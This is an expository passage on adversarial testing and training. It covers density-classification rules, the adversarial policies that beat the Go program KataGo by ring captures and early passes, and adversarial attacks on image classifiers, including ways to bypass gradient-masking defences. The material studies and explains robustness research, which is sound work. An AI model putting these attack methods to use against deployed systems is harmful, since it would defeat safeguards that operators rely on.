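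The advantage over random tests may be smaller than the table suggests. In 1997, Pagie and Hogeweg reported success in 45% of runs with coevolution and 35% with random tests, from 20 runs each. They started every evolved test at the same point, whereas Williams scattered the starting points. When he used their starting point, his success rate fell to about theirs. He could not explain, even with Pagie's help, why random tests had worked better for them than for him.

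### Exact answers on a changed mixture of inputs

As with sorting networks, correct scores could still mislead, because they depended on which inputs the rule met. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if rule $x$ is right on input $z$ and 0 otherwise. The true goal and the score are then

$$G(x) = \sum_z P(z)\,c(x,z), \qquad S(x) = \sum_z Q(z)\,c(x,z),$$

where $P$ is the mixture of inputs that the designers care about and $Q$ is the mixture that the adversary supplies. The evaluator's error $e$ is zero, but $S$ and $G$ can still rank two rules differently.

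On the eleven-cell ring, for example, an adversary can find 825 inputs that defeat that rule, all with a majority of 0s and at least two adjacent 1s. A rule that always answers 0 gets every one of them right. Selection on those inputs would replace a rule that is 60% accurate with one that is 50% accurate, even though the evaluator made no mistakes.

A candidate that is right on every input gets the top score under any mixture of inputs. Some sorting networks are right on every input, so an unrepresentative set of tests can slow the search for them without changing which networks are best. No known rule for 149 cells is right on every input. Each gets some inputs right at the expense of others, and $Q$ affects which ones. Ground truth guarantees that each failure the adversary finds is real, but not that the reward for it is proportional to how much it matters.

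One response is to stop adding the results into a single score. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* describes *Pareto-coevolution*, which treats each opponent or test as a separate dimension of the evaluation. On the eleven-cell ring, the 60% rule would then survive as long as some input with a majority of 1s remained, because the rule that always answers 0 gets such inputs wrong. If all those inputs had died out, the 60% rule would lose this protection.

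A distorted mixture can still be useful. Pagie and Mitchell's adversary raised the number of successful runs from two to 86, and Williams's succeeded where scoring on the true goal failed every time. Designers can also choose the final rule by estimating $G$ on random inputs, but this cannot restore any generality lost to the evolved patterns, because it only selects among rules that the search has produced. Pagie and Mitchell's averages of 0.76 and 0.80 already include such a selection, since they refer to the most accurate rule in each run, measured on random inputs.

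## Go programs trained by playing themselves

In the density classification task, a separate population supplied the inputs used to test each rule. In self-play, a Go program is tested only by copies of itself. The rules of Go still determine the winner of every game correctly, but the copies have the same weaknesses as the program and so rarely test for them.

### Number games

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, devised three "number games" in which each player is just a number or a pair of numbers. An observer can tell how good a player is from its numbers, but selection depends only on who beat whom. The invented players below have two numbers each, and their true quality is the sum of the two.

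In one of the games, each player is a pair of numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher value on the number where the two differ most. Suppose the current opponents are (40, 26), (45, 28) and (50, 24). The players (60, 30) and (60, 22) both beat all three, because the gap is always larger on the first number, so they get the same score even though their totals are 90 and 82. If random changes do more harm than good, as they usually do, the second number will drift down, and selection will not respond until it has fallen far enough to decide a match. An opponent from outside this group, such as (44, 44), could reveal the difference sooner. It loses to (60, 30) on the first number, where the gap is 16 against 14, but beats (60, 22) on the second, where the gap is 22 against 16.

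An outsider in this game at least has to be good. When each player leads on one number, the player with the larger lead wins, and so the winner has the higher total. Another of the games reverses the rule, so that the number on which the players differ least decides the winner. In that game, the player with the lower total wins when each leads on one number.

| Player | Numbers | Total | Beats | Deciding gap |
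|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10) | 20 | B | 3 on the first number, against 4 on the second |
| B | (7, 6) | 13 | C | 1 on the second number, against 4 on the first |
| C | (11, 5) | 16 | A | 1 on the first number, against 5 on the second |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so wins cannot rank the three. A process that keeps a single champion and replaces it with whatever beats it can also get steadily worse. Starting from A, the champion can become C, then B, then (8, 2), then (4, 3). All four defeats are scored correctly, yet the champion's total falls from 20 to 7. A would beat (4, 3), but the process discarded A when it lost to C.

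Populations are less likely than a single champion to lose good strategies, but they can still lose them. In *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Benford and Lehre (2025) study whether coevolving populations keep a *strict Nash equilibrium* after finding it. This is a pair of strategies where either side does worse if it alone switches. They prove that the populations will not reliably keep the equilibrium if mutation is too strong compared with selection. If mutation is weak enough, the populations are overwhelmingly likely to keep it for a time that grows exponentially with population size. However, very weak mutation also slows the search for new strategies.

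A real game may not behave like this. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit the player. They also cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that cycles become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger. These points suggest that a weak opponent should rarely beat a superhuman Go program.

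### KataGo and its attackers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever holds more of the board wins. A program can count the score, so the evaluator's error $e$ is again zero.

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead through continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move. To train, KataGo plays itself and adjusts the network to match the moves that the search favored and the results of the games. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days (days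 of work by one V100 graphics chip), and they estimate that with 4,096 visits it was already much stronger than the best human players.

The attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. Each started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When an attacker looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network, which it could query without access to the weights. An attacker that loses every game learns slowly, so it first faced early versions of KataGo without search, then the latest version, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

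The first successful attacker took 20 GPU-days to train, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It secured one corner, left some stones in KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass. Under the computer rules in use, those stones stayed on the board and KataGo got no points for the territory around them. The attacker arguably exploited a scoring convention, since human players would normally agree to remove such stones as dead. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was configured to use. When they barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

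The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker that wins by an ordinary capture. The attacker builds a small group that looks certain to be captured, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, which the paper calls a *cyclic* group. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring with a move that an average player would find, but it plays elsewhere and loses all the stones at once. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

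This attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 97% of 1,000 games against the unpatched one with 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but the attacker had learned to compensate by setting traps that take more moves to close. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it chose a losing move in all five.

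The attacker plays Go poorly. An author who was new to the game beat it, and it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, which is the same loop as A, B and C.

People can carry out the attack too. One author, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. The author won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a professional beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs. The attacker itself won about 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two of these programs, without having trained against either.

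In the max-min formula, a 97% win rate for the attacker means KataGo's worst-case score with 4,096 visits was at most 3%. Self-play could not have revealed this, because a program wins about half its games against an exact copy of itself however well it plays. Its developers have to measure progress in some other way, usually against other programs or its own earlier versions, but those opponents had the same weakness.

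### A blind spot that both players share

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information around the ring of stones without detecting that it has returned to where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this idea. They swapped one or two stones so that the ring no longer closed, while leaving the best move and the fate of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

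Training would normally remove the mistake if opponents punished it. But suppose, using invented numbers, that a player could capture a certain ring with 95% probability and that KataGo's network estimates the chance at 1%. When KataGo plays itself, the opponent uses the same network, so it also estimates 1% and plays elsewhere. The ring survives, which seems to confirm the estimate. Occasional random moves would rarely expose the error, because a single good move against a ring achieves little. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker started its inner group at move 20, began the encirclement at move 74 and closed the trap at move 189.

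One of KataGo's developers gave a similar account in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work by some of the same researchers. The developer wrote that self-play explores normal fights between large groups fairly well, but rings are rare in it, so the network has too little data to learn them. In the notation of the previous section, self-play supplies a mixture $Q$ that gives almost no weight to rings. $Q$ might be a fair sample of ordinary games between strong players, but it badly underrepresents the games that someone trying to beat KataGo would play.

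### Three attempts at repair

Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, about 0.08% of self-play games started from them. He picked the positions by hand from the attacker's games and spent hours adding variations, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

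Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They wanted a program that makes no losing blunder a human would avoid and that nobody can beat without a lot of computation. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets where they matter most.

| Defence | Original attacker | Attackers trained against the defence |
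|---|---|---|
| None | 97% (4,096) | – |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 0% | 47% (4,096) |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096); 91% (512) |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% (65,536); 81% (512) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The attack that won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version doesn't use rings. The attacker sets up a shape in which KataGo needlessly lets two stones be captured, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's network receives this rule as an input, but the developer found that its predictions for these positions don't change when the rule does. The developer's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as always harmless because it often occurs in ordinary games where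 the rule makes no difference. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so more search corrects it more easily than the ring mistake.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and from the newest ring attack to its training data. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games with 65,536 visits. The defence made the attacks less reliable than in 2022 but did not remove the weakness.

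Their second defence alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the updated KataGo. Each version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on when it used 256 visits. It could usually beat all the earlier attackers too, because its training data still included games from every previous round. This is historical progress in the sense used in the introduction. However, the final attacker still won 42% of its games against the final version of KataGo when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

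All the attackers in the nine rounds captured rings. The rings differed in size and place, and the groups inside them differed in shape, but these differences barely affect how hard the attack is for a human to answer. KataGo's developer explains that there are so many variants because several features can combine. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and either group may be racing a third one for liberties. Once an attacker has found a combination that works, training does little to push it toward others, so each round showed KataGo only a small part of the problem.

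Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker that had no access to the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games against the final version when that version used 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train that version. At 4,096 visits, the attacker won only 4% of games, and further training stopped helping. The original attacker had carried over to high visit counts much more easily. The nine rounds therefore protected KataGo against a new attacker with limited computing, provided KataGo searched enough.

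Their third defence tested whether the network's design caused the vulnerability. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use, or probably use, convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe and then misapply it to a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* puts its strength just short of superhuman with 32,768 visits. The original attacker, with no new training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore at most part of the cause.

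### The cost of attack and the cost of defence

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. Their attackers often needed only a small share of the computing that went into the programs they beat, between 5% and 26% in the nine-round experiment. But most of that computing went into making KataGo good at Go rather than defending it against attacks. Within the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defence. If the final attacker's 26% includes all the earlier rounds of attack, the defence accounted for at most about 1.4% of the final program's total.

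By this measure, fixing a vulnerability took much less compute than finding it. Defence was still difficult because each repair covered little beyond the attack that had prompted it, while an attacker needed only one variant that still worked. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and that the obstacle is the compute needed to find them. The repairs do increase the compute that new attacks require. Wang and colleagues guessed from their training curve that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 version with 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days, roughly two thirds of what KataGo's own training had used by 2022.

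None of these results fits the usual form of the exploitation reading, because no player gained anything by deceiving the evaluator. Even the attacker that relied on KataGo passing too early won under the agreed rules, and the copies that KataGo plays in training do not exploit scoring errors either. Training against those copies made KataGo extremely strong but left it with a weakness, because they tested too narrow a range of positions. The outside attackers found real weaknesses that the designers could repair, as adversaries should under the robustness reading. But the repairs did not generalise well, so finding real weaknesses was not enough to make KataGo robust.

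It is less clear how much self-play contributes to the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues call it a likely cause, mainly because the vulnerable programs share it and the transformer experiment made the main alternative less plausible. They also say the cause may be deep learning in general. Their results give some support to this, because the defended programs had trained on many examples of rings and still failed on new ones. A better opponent can supply the missing positions, but the network still has to generalize correctly from them.

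For *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One was purely convolutional and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. They tested both on 24 games by the original ring attacker. The attack's estimated probability of success was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The convolutional network was highly vulnerable even though it had never played itself, so the rarity of rings in the training data may be enough to cause the vulnerability, whatever the source of the games.

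The drop from 70% to 24% is harder to interpret as a defence. Both networks learned from the same games, so the drop probably comes from the mixed network's design. However, the test used old games by an attacker that had trained against KataGo. Wu's hand-picked positions had already cut that attacker's win rate to zero, and retraining the attacker restored much of it. Ju and colleagues' result does not show how well the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

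Wang, Tseng and their colleagues all suggest replacing the single self-play opponent with more varied opponents. In one method, policy-space response oracles, each new player trains against a mixture of the earlier ones, which preserves old strategies and rewards players for finding new weaknesses. Another method, used for the board game Stratego, aims directly at a Nash equilibrium. Players trained with these methods might discover the ring attack without outside help, though neither team tested them on Go. A varied population could still share a weakness if all its members learn in the same way.

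## Image classifiers trained on adversarial examples

A few extra calculations produce an attack on almost any image, so designers of image classifiers can create a new attack on every training image each time they train on that image. KataGo's developers had a harder task, because they could train it only on attacks that someone had already found, and finding a new one could take thousands of GPU-days.

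An *adversarial example* is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. An altered photograph of a cat still looks like the same cat to a person, but the classifier labels it "dog". Classifiers misclassify such images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much stronger (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016). RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist these attacks, includes an ordinary classifier for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the ordinary classifier correctly labels 94.78% of the original test images and 0.00% of the attacked ones.

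### The worst change within a limit

*Adversarial training* means training a candidate on inputs that an adversary chose to make it fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ z+\delta,\ y)\right].$$

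Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $z$ for an image, $y$ for its label and $\delta$ for the adversary's change to the image. The loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives the label a low probability. The adversary may change each number in the image by at most $\varepsilon$, and the images it can reach form the *ε-ball* around the original. On CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ is usually 8/255, so a colour value on the scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8.

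This is the max-min formula from the introduction, averaged over images. It uses a loss instead of a score, so the minimum and maximum swap places. If the loss is low for every allowed $\delta$, no attack within the limit can succeed. Red teams that look for harmful prompts to a language model have no similarly exact definition of which attacks are allowed.

The label $y$ stays the same whatever the adversary does, so the designers don't have to look at the altered images. Keeping the label fixed assumes that no allowed change alters what the image shows.

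A hypothetical classifier for three-pixel images shows how an attack works. It multiplies the pixels by the weights 1, −2 and 0.5, adds the results to get a score, and labels the image "cat" if the score is positive. An adversary who can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers the score the most by subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the pixels with positive weights and adding $\varepsilon$ to the one with a negative weight. The score then falls by $\varepsilon(1+2+0.5) = 3.5\varepsilon$.

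| ε | Worst allowed pixels | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.50 | cat |
| 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.15 | cat |
| 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | −0.20 | dog |

The adversary can flip the classifier's answer once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. A classifier with the weights 1, 0 and 0 would give the same image a score of 0.7, and an adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ could lower that only to 0.5. This classifier would be more robust on this image, but it would lose any information in the other two pixels that helps tell cats from dogs. Adversarial training often involves this kind of tradeoff.

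The arithmetic also explains why tiny changes can do so much damage. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier gave them all weights of the same size, random changes of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ would mostly cancel out, but an adversary could make every change push the score in the same direction. The adversary would then move the score about 55 times ($\sqrt{3072}$) as far as random changes typically would.

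### Projected gradient descent

In the three-pixel example the best direction is the same everywhere, so a single step finds the worst change. A neural network's response bends, and the best direction changes along the way. Mądry and colleagues therefore search with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes several small steps:

1. Start from a random point in the ε-ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each number, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
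3. Move every number by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a number is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then adjust the classifier's weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 replace $\delta$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, z+\delta, y))\big).$$

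For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. The older *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

PGD may not find the worst change, because it can stop at a point where every small move lowers the loss even though a more distant point has a higher loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a classifier trained against PGD would resist those attacks too.

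### Gains in robustness and losses in ordinary accuracy

Later tests have mostly supported that conjecture for their CIFAR-10 classifier. Its accuracy is less than two percentage points below the original figure under AutoAttack, a newer set of four attacks that RobustBench uses to test its entries.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
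| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 20-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, their leaderboard entry, AutoAttack | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry in 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, best entry in 2026 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The 2026 figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust classifiers from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The newest entry Bunzel found dates from 2024, so these figures may miss more recent progress. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first on CIFAR-10. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs than CIFAR-10, and its limit is only 4/255.

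These results are good evidence that the adversary built robustness. It found real errors, training removed many of them, and the improvement held up against attacks not used in training. Extra training data, as well as better adversaries, contributed to the later gains. In late 2020, the best entry that used extra data had 65.87% accuracy under attack, while the best without it had 57.14% with the same type of network.

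Larger networks also help. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up assigning every image to the same class, even though they could learn an accurate classifier from ordinary images. Like Cartlidge and Bullock's disengaged populations, they faced an adversary too strong to learn from.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary classifiers with the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on original CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The best robust CIFAR-10 entry is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%.

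Whether robustness is worth the lower accuracy on unattacked images depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the best ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, as the ordinary one on RobustBench does, and all errors are equally bad. The best robust entry then makes fewer errors overall only if someone attacks more than about 7% of the images. On ImageNet the threshold is about 16%. Training as if every image were under attack is another case of the mixture problem from the density classification task, since the adversary's mixture $Q$ can differ greatly from the mixture $P$ on which the classifier will be used.

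### One-step attacks that the classifier learns to defeat

PGD takes a lot of compute because each step requires another gradient. Training with FGSM takes much less, but the classifier can learn to make FGSM fail without becoming robust.

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier with FGSM. It classified 76.6% of the original images correctly, but its accuracy rose to between 86.2% and 88.7% on images altered by FGSM.

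They suspect that the attack revealed the correct label, an effect they call *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to raise the loss, and it does so in a simple, predictable way. With the three-pixel classifier, it always lowers the first and third pixels of a cat image and raises the second, and it does the reverse to a dog image. A more flexible classifier could learn to recognise the cat pattern and answer "cat", whatever the image shows.

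The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack that pushes each image toward the class with the lowest predicted probability, and so does not need the label. The robustness was still narrow. With changes to each pixel limited to 8, a network trained this way classified 74.5% of images correctly under the one-step attack, but a similar network classified only 3.0% correctly when the attack took many small steps.

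*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of the explanation, because leaking also occurred in its experiments with attacks that did not use the true label. According to the paper, training on one-step attacks can change the network so that moving an image in the attack's direction lowers the loss instead of raising it.

A one-dimensional example shows a more extreme failure. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.5 at the original image, −0.3 halfway to the limit, and 0.4 at the limit, where a negative score means a wrong answer. The slope at the original image points toward the limit, so FGSM jumps straight to the limit, where the classifier's answer is correct. PGD takes smaller steps and stops near the halfway point, where the answer is wrong.

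Whatever attack the procedure finds, its loss is at most the worst possible loss:

$$L(\theta,\ z+\delta_{\text{found}},\ y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\ z+\delta,\ y).$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, either by making the classifier robust, which also lowers the right-hand side, or by making the worst changes harder for the procedure to find.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the name *catastrophic overfitting* to a sudden collapse during one-step training, when accuracy under PGD drops to zero even on the training images. They also found that starting the single step from a random point in the ε-ball could prevent it. Their results on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ were:

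| Attack used in training | Original images | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

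Accuracy on original images would have given no warning of the two collapses. Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders do not need strong adversaries during training, which held for their short training runs but not in general. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 a random start only delays the collapse from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th.

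A random start also helps less when the limit is larger. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 22.24% accuracy under attack at 16/255, compared with 30.65% after training with ten-step PGD. It argues that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and a one-step attack is more accurate for smaller changes, where the loss is closer to linear.

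The most direct response is to use a stronger attack during training. The main drawback is the extra computation, since training with $N$ steps of PGD takes roughly $N$ times as long as ordinary training. In the table, seven steps took five to six times as long as one, and both used the same general techniques for faster training. On ImageNet, *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) used 30 steps and either 64 or 128 graphics processors. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, accuracy on original images fell by 20 to 25 percentage points, depending on the size of the network.

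Other ways of dealing with the collapse take less computation. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a classifier recovers if training switches to PGD for a few batches of images whenever a collapse begins. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead adds a term to the training loss. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a recent one-step method still fell to 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at the largest perturbation limit tested. The extra term raised this to 3.46%, close to the 4.13% that ten-step PGD achieved, though none of the methods gave much robustness at that limit.

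### Defences that hide the gradient

A classifier can also look robust because the attack used to test it has no gradient to follow. Suppose the three-pixel classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before adding up the score. Very small changes to a pixel now almost never affect the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The pixels 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 still produce "dog", but the attack does not find them. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

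An attacker can bypass the rounding by ignoring it when computing the gradient and applying it only when checking the classifier's answer. The gradient then points in the right direction again. If the defence instead alters images at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used such methods against nine defences from one major conference, all presented as resistant to attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the attacks reduced six of these to between 0% and 9% accuracy and the seventh to 55%. The other two used adversarial training, including Mądry and colleagues' classifier, which still got 47% of CIFAR-10 images right under attack.

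Training didn't necessarily cause these failures, since researchers had built several of the defences in ways that disrupt gradients. But researchers were selecting defences by their scores against standard attacks, and defences that disabled those attacks scored well. The inequality for one-step attacks also applies here, because a weak attack gives too high an estimate of robustness. The problem continued after 2018. In late 2020, RobustBench listed four published defences that classified between 89% and 94% of original images correctly, but at most 1.35% under AutoAttack.

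Athalye and colleagues describe several warning signs that a classifier is less robust than it appears. One is that a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps. Another is that the classifier doesn't fail completely when the adversary can change an image without limit. Mądry and colleagues give an example of the second sign, an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy when the adversary could change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.7$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing each pixel by at most 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey, so the attack in that paper must have missed most of the changes that would have fooled the classifier.

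Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the absence of the warning signs does not prove a defence is sound, because some defences hide their gradients without showing all the signs. Other researchers had begun to treat that absence as proof. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might be incomplete.

A more reliable approach is *adaptive evaluation*, in which researchers study a defence and design an attack specifically for it, so the adversary changes whenever the defences do. This takes a lot of expert time, and RobustBench notes that such tests are by definition not standardised, which makes them hard to compare. Its leaderboard instead runs the same attacks on every entry, restricts the kinds of classifier that can enter, and accepts adaptive attacks from outside. Even a careful adaptive evaluation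 can miss an attack that would break the defence, so no number of failed attacks proves it secure.

It is possible to prove how robust a very small network is. Wong and colleagues used an exact method on two classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a simpler set of images. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the one trained with PGD classified 97.66% of images correctly under PGD attack, and the exact method proved that 96.7% were safe from every allowed change. PGD had therefore missed successful attacks on only about 1% of images. The calculation was too large to finish at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and for networks trained on larger sets of images.

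### A limit on pixels is not a limit on meaning

Even if the adversary always found the worst change in the ε-ball, the classifier could still miss the true goal, because the ball is only a proxy for the changes a person would not see. Mądry and colleagues chose the ball to capture visual similarity, and they call for better definitions of that similarity.

The ball leaves out many harmless changes. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change some pixel values by far more than 8, but few people would notice. The ball can also include changes that matter, especially when $\varepsilon$ is large. When it does, the designers train the classifier to ignore something it should notice.

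In an invented data set, each image has a faint arrow and a bold border. The true label is the arrow's direction, which appears in the image as 0.1 for right and −0.1 for left. The border is 1 or −1, and in this data set its sign always matches the arrow's. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the adversary can reverse the arrow but not the border.

| What the classifier uses | Original images | Under attack, by the original label | Reversed arrows, by their new direction |
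|---|---|---|---|
| The arrow | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The border | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Adversarial training would favor the classifier that uses the border, although the border has nothing to do with the true goal. The classifier that uses the arrow is right about the altered images, but it is penalized because the evaluator still uses the old label. This is the same problem as the misprinted answer key in the introduction. In sorting networks, cellular automata and Go, the evaluator scored every encounter correctly. Here the label is correct for the original image, but the adversary can alter the image so that the label becomes wrong.

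In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show that real classifiers have this problem, which they call excessive invariance. They made small changes to images that led human labellers to assign a different class, while the classifiers kept their original answers. Some of these classifiers came with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit could affect their answer, so they were guaranteed to misclassify the altered images.

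Tramèr and colleagues also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made classifiers worse at detecting such changes. They traced the problem to features in standard data sets that predict the label and persist through large changes, as the border does in the invented example.

The risk that adversarial training makes a classifier insensitive to meaningful changes in an image depends on how large the perturbations can be. Athalye and colleagues treat CIFAR-10 images that differ by about 8/255 as visually identical, so changes of that size should rarely alter what a photograph shows. The MNIST limit of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, leaves much more room for meaningful changes. High accuracy under attack at 8/255 is therefore still good evidence of useful robustness, but at larger limits robustness is harder to distinguish from insensitivity.

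One response is to train and test classifiers against several types of change. Athalye and colleagues note that training only against changes limited at each pixel gives limited protection when attackers measure the size of a change differently, for instance by adding it up across all pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues that testing under several such measures reveals failures that testing under one misses. Training against the worst of three types, with ten steps each, also takes longer, because the attacks need 30 gradients per image instead of ten.

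Training on more types of change makes the proxy less narrow but does not fix excessive invariance. The classifier must still give the same answer throughout the original ball, and now over other altered images as well, some of which may also show something different. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* suggests a partial remedy. It adapts $\varepsilon$ to each training image instead of fixing it, and recovered more than ten points of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. In principle, a smaller limit for images close to another class would also let the classifier change its answer when an alteration moves them into that class, but it would protect those images less.

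People could instead relabel the altered images, but the adversary makes new ones on every pass through the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even Wong and colleagues' fastest schedule, with 15 passes, would require 750,000 human judgements.

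## Language models trained against red teams

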